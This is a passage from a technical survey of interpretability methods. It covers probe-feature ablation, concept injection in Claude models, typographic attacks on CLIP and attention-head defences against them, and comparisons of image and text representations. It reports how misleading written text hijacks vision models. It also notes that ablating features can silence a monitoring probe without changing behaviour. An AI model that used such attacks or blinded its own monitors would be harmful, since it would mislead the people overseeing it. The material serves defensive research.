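For toxicity and sentiment, removing the probe-only features eliminated much of the score but never changed the top token. Removing the output-only features changed the top token but left the score largely intact. The two sets therefore partly serve as controls for each other. Removing about 347 output-only features didn't affect the toxicity score, so removing features doesn't always lower it. Removing the same number of random active features would be a stricter control for the output, because the output-only sets were larger than the probe-only sets, four times as large for reasoning.

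Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output use separable mechanisms. The results for the shared features don't fit that conclusion well, since removing those features lowered the truthfulness score by 93% and changed the next token in 67% of cases. The test also measures only the most likely next token. An intervention might leave that token unchanged but alter the probabilities of other tokens or what the model writes later.

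A probe used for monitoring may detect something that doesn't appear in the model's next word. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult and continues with the word "removed". Although the continuation looks harmless, the model may still have represented the insult. But a lower probe score doesn't mean that the model's behaviour has changed. A developer who ablated the probe-only features to make a model safer might only stop the probe from detecting the concept, and checking the outputs would not reveal the mistake.

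Knowing which features drive a probe also helps identify what the probe tracks. Two first-layer features largely predicted the score of Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe. One responds to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. Palit and colleagues had trained the probe on pairs of toxic sentences and cleaned-up versions on the same topic, and they expected it to isolate harmful intent. Matching the topic still left the offensive words as a cue. The ablation shows that the probe-only features produce the score, but a probe for offensive vocabulary would give the same result.

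### Injecting a concept while the model reads something else

Steering usually aims to change behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test whether Claude models can report what someone has added to their activations. Lindsey calls this concept injection. To build a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words in the same prompt. (Some Claude models accept images, but these experiments used text.)

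In the most relevant experiment, Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word at every token of a sentence as the model read it. One version of the prompt asked the model which word it was thinking about, and another asked it to repeat the sentence. For the first, a judge model chose which of ten words was most closely related to the answer, and the answer counted as correct if the judge chose the injected word, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, the model had to repeat the sentence exactly.

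Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, all the models did well above chance at answering both questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when the vector was injected about two-thirds of the way through the network at intermediate strength. The model could use the injected information for one question and the written words for the other, so the vector didn't act as if someone had typed "bread" into the sentence.

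Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since earlier work had found more abstract representations in middle and late layers. The model may copy the sentence accurately because adding a vector at one layer doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, so attention heads there can still carry the words forward. He describes the result as an existence proof. He also notes that removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt seemed to reduce performance substantially in the Opus models.

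In a harder test, Lindsey told the model he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Opus 4.1 both reported an injection and identified the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It had to report the injection before naming the word, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

### Why a representation the model can name may still be tied to a word

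If a model can answer "bread" after a vector is injected, the injected representation is verbalisable, meaning that the model can put it into words. The vector may represent the concept of bread, but a vector that only prepares the model to say "bread" would produce the same answer.

In the last layer, leaving aside a rescaling step, the model scores each token w by taking the product of the activation with that token's output vector, u_w·h. Steering there by αv changes the score by

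α(u_w·v).

Suppose that u_w·v is 3 for "bread" and 0.1 for both "loaf" and the German "Brot", while another vector gives 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 for the same words. If asked to name a word, the model would output "bread" with either vector, but only the second gives much weight to other ways of expressing the concept. A vector in an earlier layer can have the same effect less directly, by activating whatever part of the model plans its next words.

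Lindsey's vectors could well contain such a plan, because he recorded them just as the model was about to write about a word named in the prompt. One of his other experiments seems to rely on this. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had injected the vector for that word beforehand, the model was more likely to say it had been intentional. Injecting vectors for other words didn't have the same effect, nor did injecting the right vector after the inserted word. Lindsey suggests that the injection made it look as if the model had planned to say the word.

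Representations of the same word can also differ in how close they are to being output. When Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations became more similar to the "aquariums" vector. In Claude 3 models, some of this similarity remained in the last layer, which Lindsey compares to a motor impulse. In Opus 4.1, it had disappeared by the last layer. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.1 was about to write the word, but its middle layers could still represent the word itself. The instruction contained the word "aquariums", after all, and similarity often stayed above its baseline even when models were told not to think about them.

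Better tests would have the model use the representation without naming the concept. After injecting a vector for "bread" into an unrelated sentence, a researcher could ask the model whether the injected concept is something that goes stale, to define it without using the word, or to answer in Japanese. The study by Dumas and colleagues comes close to this, since the model defined a concept in English that it had received only from words in other languages. The vector should also come from descriptions that never use the word, such as "flour and water, risen and baked".

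### How interventions can mislead

Unnatural activations are the most obvious danger. As Lindsey increased the injection strength, the injected concept took over the answers. With "vegetables", the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and at high enough strengths it often produced garbled text. Such output says little about what the direction does in normal use. A researcher can limit this by setting the score to a value s that real examples reach,

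h′ = h + (s − h·v)v.

If genuine mentions of bread score between 3 and 8, steering the score to 6 is more informative than steering it to 40. Even a score of 6 may never occur naturally in a sentence about something else. Patching uses activations that did occur, but a whole activation carries more than the concept. In the first experiment by Dumas and colleagues, patching transferred the output language along with the concept of a book.

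Backup pathways can make an important representation look unimportant. Llama-2-7b could still copy English words with either group of heads ablated, apparently because the other group was sufficient. Someone who ablated only the concept-copying heads and tested only English copying would wrongly conclude that those heads don't contribute to it. The researcher could ablate both groups together, or choose a task that only one of them can do. Later layers may also restore a direction that an earlier ablation removed, so projecting that direction out at every subsequent layer is often worthwhile.

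Collateral damage is likely when a direction mixes several things. An "iPod" direction that comes from labelled players only, for example, combines a concept vector a with a word vector b. If both have length 1 and are at right angles, the unit direction is v = (a + b)/√2. Ablating it from an activation that contains only the concept gives

a − (a·v)v = a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2.

Half of the concept remains, and the activation now contains a negative amount of the word. If the model then fails at both spelling and inference, the result does little to support either hypothesis, because the ablation changed both the concept and the word. The same happens on a smaller scale with any two directions that aren't perpendicular. Tests on unrelated material help detect this kind of damage. For instance, Lindsey injected his vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions to check that they didn't just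 make the model say yes.

The last problem is a missing or unsuitable control. In Lindsey's detection test, random vectors had no effect until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, while concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. At that length, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, and the words it named followed no obvious pattern. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell how much of the concept vectors' effect came from disturbing the activations in general.

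However, a random direction is a poor control for ablation. In 4,096 dimensions, it contains on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it will almost never matter. A fairer control is a direction along which activations vary about as much as they do along v, such as one for an unrelated concept. It also means little that a word direction and a concept direction are nearly perpendicular because, as Lee and colleagues point out, random directions in high-dimensional spaces usually are too. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/64.

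Even a suitable unrelated direction controls only for the general effect of disturbing the model. To separate the concept from its word, a researcher needs two directions of equal length, one from descriptions of bread that never name it and one from sentences about the word, such as "'Bread' has five letters". If both make the model output "bread", but only the first makes it produce text about bread going stale, the first direction carries something beyond the word.

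## Separating written words from depicted objects in image encoders

Image encoders are a good place to test whether a model keeps things and their names apart. An object and its written label usually occupy different patches of a photograph, so researchers can change or block one without the other. This is harder in text, where the word "iPod" may be the only sign of an iPod. Most of the work on image encoders aims to defend CLIP against typographic attacks by removing the influence of writing. Researchers can learn what a unit represents from this work only if they know whether a defence removes just the letters or also the meaning the letters convey.

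### How strongly writing competes with the picture

SCAM is the largest collection of real-world typographic attacks, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots. Across 99 vision-language models, accuracy on SCAM fell by an average of 26% under attack. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. CLIP chose the ink colour for 16.7% of images and the colour named by the word for 81.1%.

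Work on defences mostly uses the same few test sets:

- RTA-100 has 1,000 attacked images of objects from 100 categories.
- Disentangling has 180 photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes.
- PAINT has 110 photographs of the same kind.
- ImageNet-100 has clean photographs from 100 classes. Researchers add writing to them with software, and use the originals to check that a defence hasn't damaged ordinary recognition.

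Writing in an image could move the image's vector towards the wrong caption in two ways. The caption's vector may encode the word's spelling, which matches the letters in the image, or the letters may lead the image encoder to represent the concept, which the caption also expresses. Accuracy under attack is the same in both cases.

### Two projections of CLIP's output

CLIP's image encoder can match photographs of objects, as well as scenes, with images of their written class names. Materzyńska and colleagues found that it chose the right name for 10.58% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Because CLIP could also read nonsense strings, they looked for one part of its output that represents spelling and another that represents what the picture shows.

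Each of their training examples has five parts:

1. a photograph, for instance of an apple
2. its label as text, "an image of an apple"
3. a picture of an unrelated string, such as "violin", on a white background
4. the same string as text
5. the photograph with the string written on it

Half of the strings are nonsense. CLIP turns each part into a vector z of 512 numbers, and a matrix W with k rows reduces it to k numbers, Wz. Training adjusts W so that some pairs of parts match and others don't. The loss for a pair is the same one OpenAI used to train CLIP. It measures how poorly each item in a batch is matched to its own partner.

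Three pairs match because of the object: the photograph and its label, the written-on photograph and the label, and the two photographs. Another three match because of the writing: the picture of the string and its text, the written-on photograph and that text, and the written-on photograph and the picture of the string. The two projections have opposite losses:

L_spell = writing losses − object losses + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

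L_forget = object losses − writing losses + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

In practice, each projection worked best with all three of the losses it minimises and only one of the three it maximises.

The last term is small when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. W then keeps k directions of CLIP's space and drops the rest, without stretching anything. Without this term, training damages the space, and the "forget" projection's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs falls from 50.37% to 12.89%.

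The spelling projection worked best with 64 dimensions, and the "forget" projection, which keeps the visual content, worked best with 256. The table shows how often each projection matched an item with the right text.

| Task | CLIP (512 dimensions) | Spelling projection (64) | Visual projection (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to class name | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Photograph with a string on it to class name | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
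| Picture of a real word to the word | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Picture of a nonsense string to the string | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |

The spelling projection is close to an ideal detector of word forms, since it recognises objects barely better than chance and reads nonsense almost as well as real words. The visual projection raised accuracy on the Disentangling photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%, although the only writing in its training pictures had been added by software. It also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 6 points, so the directions it removed carried some information about objects.

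Training the visual projection pushed the written-on photograph away from the writing in every respect in which the two matched, including meaning, so we can't conclude that the projection removes letters and keeps meanings. Some information about real words survives, since the projection still matched 1.39% of them, compared with 0.09% of nonsense strings and about 0.005% expected from guessing. That could be a trace of meaning, or just CLIP's greater familiarity with common letter sequences.

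Typed words seem to keep their meaning under the visual projection. The researchers had an image generator adjust its pictures until CLIP's vector for the picture resembled its vector for a typed prompt. With unmodified CLIP, a prompt such as "peas" often produced pictures with the word spelled out. With the visual projection, the pictures showed what the prompt named without spelling it out, apart from some texture that looked like an unfamiliar script. Text-recognition software found the prompt's letters more often in pictures made with the spelling projection, by 54.92 percentage points. But a typed prompt enters through the text encoder, so this is weak evidence about what happens to a printed word in the image encoder.

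### Finding the attention heads that carry writing

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced where in the encoder writing gains its influence, which a projection of the final vector doesn't show. They studied five transformer versions of CLIP, from the small ViT-B to the very large ViT-bigG. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each ImageNet-100 photograph, then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other the written label.

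The object probes improved gradually from layer to layer. The probes for the written label did poorly in the first half of the network, improved sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% in the last layer. Accuracy tended to rise after the attention heads and fall after the MLPs, so the heads seem to bring the writing into the class token. (With only 100 labels, a probe could learn 100 letter patterns, so its accuracy shows that the writing has arrived but not whether its meaning has.)

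To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little writing of their own. For each head, they measured

attention score = class token's attention to patches with text / its attention to all patches,

and added this up over the photographs. A few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The accuracy of the written-label probe rose steeply only after the layers that contain them.

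The text was always in the same place, so a head that attends to the bottom of any picture would also score highly. A high score alone therefore isn't enough to count as a reading head, and the method tests each candidate by ablation:

1. Take the heads in order of their score. Set the next head's contribution to the class token to zero, along with the contributions of all heads selected so far, but leave the patches unchanged.
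2. Skip the head if this doesn't improve accuracy on photographs with random added labels.
3. Stop if accuracy on clean photographs is now at least 1 point below the original model's. Otherwise, add the head to the selection.
4. Stop after ten skips in a row.

The method selected 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L, the largest share in any model. Ablating them raised accuracy on RTA-100 by 11.9 to 16.6 points and on Disentangling by 9.4 to 31.1. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 photographs changed by less than 1 point, though ViT-L's accuracy at recognising aircraft fell by 1.74 points. The method also worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one collection, misleading text had lowered that model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablation raised it to 81.4%.

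A further experiment changed the heads' attention by degrees. The class token can attend to itself as well as to the patches. Hufe and colleagues fixed its attention to itself at α and rescaled the rest:

new attention to a patch = (1 − α) × old attention to the patch / old attention to all patches.

Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to patches with text and 0.2 to other patches. With α = 0.9, the text gets only 0.1 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.075. Raising α weakened the attacks and lowering it strengthened them. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this, but the equation and the main text agree.) A graded effect in both directions is better evidence that these heads transmit the writing than a single ablation would be.

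Hufe and colleagues also examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B. Its total attention to patches was higher for photographs with added labels, but it was also high for some of the originals, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags. This attention scored 0.887 at distinguishing labelled photographs from originals, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A linear classifier trained for the same task scored 1.0, but it classified many originals with real writing in them as free of text because it had learned what the added labels looked like. The head's attention was therefore better at detecting writing, despite its lower score.

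The ablated models also became much worse at reading. Their accuracy on IIIT5K, a collection of photographed words, dropped by 8 to 30 points. This supports the claim that the selected heads carry information about writing in general, not only about the words used in attacks. But ViT-bigG still picked the right word from the shorter of two candidate lists 54.47% of the time, so either other heads carry some of this information or the selected heads aren't the whole pathway.

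A much simpler defence is to find the writing with text-recognition software and blur it. In the researchers' own comparison on ImageNet-100 with added labels, blurring gave higher accuracy than ablation in all five models, with the largest gap being 79.56% to 68.76%. Blurring removes the letters before CLIP can get anything from them, including their meaning, and this is enough to restore recognition of the object. A successful defence therefore doesn't show that the model still represents the word's meaning.

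### One sparse encoder per head

Dyslexify needs labelled photographs to choose its heads, and it measures where a head attends without examining what the head passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, addressed both points with a special transcoder. An ordinary transcoder trained on a whole attention layer can mix information from several heads in one feature. Theirs has a separate encoder for each head. With x₁ to x_h as the outputs of the h heads, it computes

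f = TopK(W₁x₁, …, W_h x_h),

ô = W_dec f + b_dec,

leaving out a constant in the first step. TopK keeps the 128 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises ‖o − ô‖², where o is what the attention layer adds to the running total. Every feature therefore belongs to exactly one head. The researchers trained these transcoders on unlabelled photographs, for the last fifth of the layers in each of five CLIP models.

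They then scored the features in two ways. The Clarity Score takes the images that activate a feature most and averages the similarity of their vectors in CLIP:

Clarity Score = average of cos(CLIP(image), CLIP(other image)) over all pairs.

A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because its images all look alike, while a feature for writing should have a low score because its images may show a camera lens, a book and a street sign that have only text in common.

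The text attribution score measures whether a feature depends on the patches with writing. The researchers added text along one edge of each picture, so they knew which patches contained it. Suppose that the class token gives patch j a share a_j of its attention, and that g_j is how well the information from that patch matches the feature. The feature's activation is then b = Σ a_j g_j. If the attention to patch j increases slightly at the expense of everything else, b changes in proportion to

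a_j(g_j − b).

A patch counts in favour of the feature only if it matches better than the attention-weighted average. T is the average of the positive values over the patches with text, R is their average over the other patches, and the score is T/(T + R).

Suppose a picture has one patch of text and one patch of an object. The text gets 0.1 of the attention and has g = 5, the object gets 0.3 and has g = 1.2, and the class token gets the other 0.6. If b = 1, then T = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and R = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the score is 0.4/0.46 = 0.87. An attention score like Dyslexify's would be only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, although the text supplies 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, or half, of the feature's activation.

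A head's score is the average of its features' scores. The researchers selected the heads whose Clarity Score was more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer or, in a second version, the heads with unusually high text attribution. They then set α to 1 in the selected heads, so that the class token attended only to itself. Selecting heads by text attribution raised accuracy on RTA-100, averaged over the five models, from 55.1% to 70.8%, and lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 81.5% to 81.1%. Selecting them by Clarity Score, which needs neither labels nor added text, gave accuracies of 69.9% and 80.5%. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced the loss of accuracy on clean photographs but gave less protection against text in the image.

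As a control, the researchers drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each with as many heads as the Clarity Score had selected, and suppressed them in the same way. On ImageNet-100 with drawn-in text, suppressing the random sets changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, compared with +12.8 to +23.3 for the selected heads. It also lowered accuracy on clean photographs far more. But in ViT-bigG the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected heads, so a gain in robustness from suppressing one chosen set wouldn't prove much without this comparison.

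### What the two scores respond to

The Clarity Score depends on CLIP's own vectors, and writing in an image affects those vectors. If a photograph of a lens and one of a street both have "goose" written on them, CLIP gives them more similar vectors than it would without the word. A feature that responds to the word would then seem to represent a coherent visual theme.

Liu and colleagues tested this by adding words to the 2,500 photographs from which they calculated the score. They measured how much accuracy was restored by suppressing each head alone, then compared that ranking of the heads with the score's ranking. On the unaltered photographs, the rank correlation was 0.611 in ViT-B/16 and 0.280 in the larger ViT-H/14. With the same five words spread over all the photographs, the correlations fell to 0.166 and 0.000. When they measured the same photographs' similarity with DINOv2, an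 image model trained without captions, the correlations were 0.592 and 0.284.

So the features had still picked out informative sets of images, and the problem was using CLIP to compare them. The score probably works as well as it does because ordinary photographs contain varied writing. It might label reading heads as visual ones on a collection of product shots from a few brands.

DINOv2 may also be somewhat sensitive to the meaning of written words. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, which found that the meaning of words written on a picture doesn't affect DINOv2's predictions and that the model groups pictures by what they show. But the paper claims that transformers can learn something about word meaning from images without captions, even after controlling for similar spelling. A researcher who switches to a model trained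 without captions, such as DINOv2, should therefore still add words to the pictures and check that the similarities hardly change.

Text attribution is also limited because it detects script, whether or not the words are readable. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the heads ranked in almost the same order in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.978) and in a similar order in ViT-H/14 (0.794). In ViT-B/16, even a blank border predicted the effect of suppressing a head about as well as real words did, so some of its "reading" heads may just attend to the edges of pictures. Borders without script were much less informative in ViT-H/14.

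Individual features within these heads can be more specific. When the researchers added 100 different words to the photographs, 69% of the features that responded to text in one late layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of their top ten images. One of the paper's examples from ordinary photographs is a feature whose images contain "Tamron" and "Tabor". The two names look alike, which suggests that this feature follows spelling, but one example doesn't show whether the other features do too. A researcher could test this by finding the word that most activates a feature, say "sofa", and comparing the feature's responses to "soda" and "couch".

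### Finding the heads with random directions

Most of these heads can be found without training sparse encoders. A few months earlier, the same group had published a training-free method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It uses thousands of random directions in each head's output instead of learned features, calculates the text attribution score for each direction and averages the scores. A head counts as a reading head if its average is more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer.

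The paper compares this to a lottery. If a random direction has probability p of being aligned well enough with a concept, then finding at least one such direction with probability P takes

K ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

draws. For p = 1% and P = 95%, that makes 299. A single head's output has far fewer dimensions than the whole activation and contains fewer unrelated concepts, so p should be higher there.

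This argument explains how one could find a good direction, but the method never picks out the winners. It averages over all the directions, and the average has a simpler interpretation. Let v_j be the information that patch j supplies to the head, and o the head's output. Over many random directions, the positive attribution of patch j averages out to a constant times

a_j‖v_j − o‖.

Without normalisation, averaging a patch's scores over all directions would give the attention to the patch multiplied by how much the patch's content differs from the head's output, which doesn't depend on any concept direction. The method normalises each direction's score before averaging, so the final number isn't exactly this, but it still describes the head as a whole. It can show that a head transmits something distinctive from the patches with writing, but not whether that is the shape of the letters,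 the identity of the word or its meaning.

This seems to be enough for selecting heads. The next table gives averages over the five models. The Dyslexify figures come from the original paper, and the replication in the study of per-head encoders got 66.1% on RTA-100. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra token to put before the class names.

| Method | Preparation | Data | RTA-100 | Clean ImageNet-100 |
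|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | None | None | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | Training by gradient descent | Labelled images with added text | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | Testing heads one at a time | Labelled images, with and without added text | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Per-head encoders, Clarity Score | Training sparse encoders | Unlabelled images | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| Per-head encoders, text attribution | Training sparse encoders | Unlabelled images, some with added text, and a small tuning set | 70.8% | 81.1% |
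| Random directions | Scoring heads only | 1,280 unlabelled images with added text | 71.7% | 81.0% |

The last three methods scored too closely on one test set for their order to mean much, but they differ greatly in computing time. Scoring the heads of ViT-H/14 with random directions took 24 seconds on one processor. Dyslexify took almost seven hours (24,237 seconds) for the same model on a newer processor, and Defense-Prefix took eleven hours. Hufe and colleagues say that a much smaller sample of images gives nearly the same heads, which would shorten Dyslexify's search. The per-head encoders need repeated passes over large samples of ImageNet's training images.

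In the study of per-head encoders, a direct measure of text attribution that uses no sparse features ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 better than the encoders did, with a rank correlation of 0.654 against 0.569. The encoders did help with the Clarity Score, whose correlation fell from 0.712 to 0.494 when a conventional transcoder of equal size replaced them. Direct attribution is therefore enough for suppressing the model's reading of text in images, but finding out what the heads transmit requires features or probes.

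The threshold for selecting heads can be fairly loose. In ViT-H/14, cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 standard deviation selected 24 and 15 heads and gave almost the same accuracy on RTA-100, 75.9% and 76.3%. A cut-off of 2 selected only four heads and gave 66.5%. With 15 heads suppressed, the model chose the written word for 15.4% of the pictures, compared with 42.0% without suppression in the paper's main results.

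In multimodal language models, suppressing such heads has helped much less. On a set of questions about pictures with misleading text, Liu and colleagues raised the average accuracy of Gemma3-12B from 48.24% to 49.78% and that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 70.11% to 71.69%, while two InternVL3.5 models hardly changed. In the later study, suppressing a random set of heads in Gemma-3 12B worked as well as suppressing the selected ones, except on the hardest questions. These models pass the vectors of all the patches to the language model, so information about the writing can reach it without going through a class token. A pathway found in CLIP may not be the one that matters in a model built on a similar encoder.

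### Does suppression remove the letters or the meaning?

Suppose a unit near the end of CLIP's image encoder responds both to photographs of iPods and to the apple with the "iPod" note. After a researcher suppresses the reading heads, the unit still responds to photographs of iPods but no longer to the apple with the note. The unit then has at least two sources of input, one of which runs through those heads. This result doesn't show that the note had activated the unit by its spelling.

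The heads copy information from patches that contain writing into the class token. Those patches may already reflect the word's meaning by the layers where the heads act, in which case suppressing the heads blocks the meaning directly. Or the patches may reflect only letter shapes, and later layers work out the meaning from what reaches the class token. Suppression then removes the meaning too, because those layers no longer receive the information they need. In both cases, the class token loses the letter shapes and the meaning.

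Several results suggest that printed words have some meaning in CLIP's image encoder, so removing its response to text could remove that meaning too. One is the match between photographs and their printed class names. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports another. A linear classifier on CLIP's vectors for pictures of sentences scored 80.5% on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The classifier might only recognise words like "dull", so its score is weak evidence that the encoder represents whole sentences, but reviews use too many different words for a handful of letter patterns to explain the score easily.

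*Language-biased image classification* (2022) reached the more sceptical conclusion that CLIP represents written words differently from pictures. It compared the similarities among CLIP's vectors for a set of photographs before and after adding words to them. Without words, the photographs formed clusters by broad category. If CLIP represented a written word and a picture of the same thing alike, the added words should have changed these clusters in a way that depended on the words' categories. They didn't, although they did make CLIP more likely to classify a photograph as the written word.

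These findings are compatible if a printed word and a photograph share only a small part of their vectors. That part could be large enough to match 10.58% of photographs with the right name out of 1,000, yet too small to rearrange the clusters. Suppression would then remove some meaning along with the surface form, but meaning would not necessarily be most of what it removes.

A researcher could also replace the caption "an image of an iPod" with "an image of a pocket music player" and keep "an image of an apple" as CLIP's other option. If the note still moves the apple's image vector towards the new caption, which shares no words with the note, the note's meaning has probably reached the vector. Using a note with a nonsense string would show how much of the shift comes from covering part of the apple. Repeating the test before and after suppressing the heads would measure how much of the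 meaning passes through them.

The spelling projection offers a way to remove letters at a point where any meaning should already be present. Because the rows of W are at right angles and have length 1, the researcher can subtract the spelling part from an image vector z,

z′ = z − WᵀWz,

and repeat the original test of matching photographs with pictures of their class names. The photographs contain mostly objects and the other pictures only words, so any remaining match has to come from what the words mean. If accuracy stays near 10.58% while CLIP can no longer match nonsense strings, the encoder represents the meaning of printed words separately from their letters. If both fall, the 64 directions may carry meaning as well as spelling, and subtracting 64 directions of similar variance that have nothing to do with writing would show whether the loss is specific to them.

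## Comparing pictures, written text and speech inside multimodal language models

A multimodal language model uses the same layers to process a photograph of an iPod, the typed word "iPod" and a recording of someone saying it. A researcher can therefore find a direction using one form of input and test it, unchanged, on another. If a direction found with typed sentences also picks out unlabelled photographs of iPods, it can't be responding only to typed letters. But a direction can pass or fail this test for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

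### Trying a direction on a new form of input

An image occupies hundreds of positions, so the researcher usually averages the activations over them first. Image activations as a group also lie in a different region from text activations, a difference that researchers call the modality gap. If m is the average image activation, an image with activation h has the score

h·v = m·v + (h − m)·v,

and the first term is the same for every image. Suppose that sentences score 4 if they mention an iPod and 0 if they don't, so the threshold is 2. Photographs with an iPod score 13 and photographs without one score 10. All of them are above the threshold, so accuracy is 50% on a balanced set, although the direction separates the photographs perfectly.

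Subtracting the average activation for neutral pictures solves this without using any labels. Another solution is to measure how often a photograph with an iPod scores higher than one without, which gives 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. A direction fitted on photographs shows how high this number could go. If that direction gets 0.95 and the text direction gets 0.80, the text direction achieves (0.80 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5) = 67% of the possible improvement over guessing.

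Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, ran a small test of this kind on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. At each layer, they computed a direction for "apple" by taking the word's activation and subtracting the average for 100 other words. They did the same for "orange", then compared both directions with 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges. In layers 1 to 15 and 22 to 34, each direction was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. In layers 16 to 21, both directions were more similar to random noise than to photographs of either fruit. In InternVL 3 8B, the directions matched the right fruit in the middle layers too.

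Two fruits are a small sample, and "orange" is also the name of a colour, so a direction that tracks the colour could also have passed the test. The crossed cells help to rule out such alternatives. A direction fitted on phrases like "the gadget that held all her songs" should respond to a picture of the music player with no writing in it, but not to a picture of a box labelled "tripod".

Even an unlabelled photograph of an iPod can mislead researchers. The model may represent the word "iPod" because it is about to write it, and a direction for the typed word would then respond to the picture. Researchers can check for this with pictures of different things that share a name. For example, they could fit a direction on sentences about bats in caves, then apply it to photographs of the animal and of cricket bats. If both score highly, the direction probably tracks the word "bat", but if only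 the animal does, it tracks something closer to the concept.

### Matching up two separately trained models

Researchers can also compare pictures and words across two models trained separately, one on images and the other on text. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used 14 vision models and 14 language models. They represented each concept by its average activation over many pictures in a vision model, and by its name's average activation over Wikipedia sentences in a language model. With these vectors as the columns of A and B, they looked for the rotation Ω that brings the two sets closest together:

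minimise ‖ΩA − B‖, with ΩᵀΩ = I.

They fitted Ω on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest. In the best pairing, the right name was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidate words for 64.1% of the concepts. Random guessing would score about 0.15%, and a baseline that described each word only by its length and frequency scored 0.61%. The vision model in that pairing was trained on category labels, which could have given it some of the structure of language. But MAE, which is trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, reached about 55%.

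The language side of the match reflects the words themselves as well as the concepts. For pictures of a royal palm, the nearest words included "palm tree" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo", "paladins" and "palmtop". MAE had never seen these words paired with pictures, so the grouping by spelling must come from the language model. Names with several meanings were also harder to match. In the best pairing, the figure was 57.2% for names with one meaning and 25.4% for names with four or more, as expected when a word's vector averages over all its uses.

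Even when a rotation aligns two models' representations well, a direction from one may not transfer unchanged to the other. If the vision model represents apples along one axis and the language model represents them along another, the two directions can be at right angles, and we can't use one to find the other without applying the rotation. Within a single model, this would mean two separate representations with the same layout. Li and colleagues showed that such layouts can arise independently, and the small network that feeds pictures into a language model could learn to convert one into the other.

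### The depth at which pictures and words meet

Researchers disagree about whether image and text representations meet in the first layer or much later, partly because their tests require different things.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders trained on text to the image positions of each layer. A low reconstruction error would mean that text features can largely describe the image activations. Because the wrong features can also produce a low error, the study had GPT-4o check whether the descriptions of the most active features fitted the picture. As Wybitul and colleagues summarise it, alignment appeared in the middle to late layers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) continued training such autoencoders on a LLaVA-family model. The autoencoders adapted quickly to text positions but more slowly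 to image positions, where their final error was also higher.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*Same Task, Different Circuits*, 2025) gave three models the same information as a picture and as text, such as an image of several objects and a list of their names. For each image position, they found the most similar text position in the same layer. The average similarity rose slowly and became high only in later layers. This could also happen if activations in general became more alike with depth, so a useful baseline would be the similarity between a picture and the text for a different picture.

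Wybitul and colleagues found alignment between words and images at much earlier layers. They took the direction for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its activations resembled that direction. They then asked GPT-5 to guess what the image showed. Given the category as a hint, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons in images made from layer 1. Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered at layers 25 and 30 for some categories. InternVL 3 showed no such drop for animals, the only category tested on that model.

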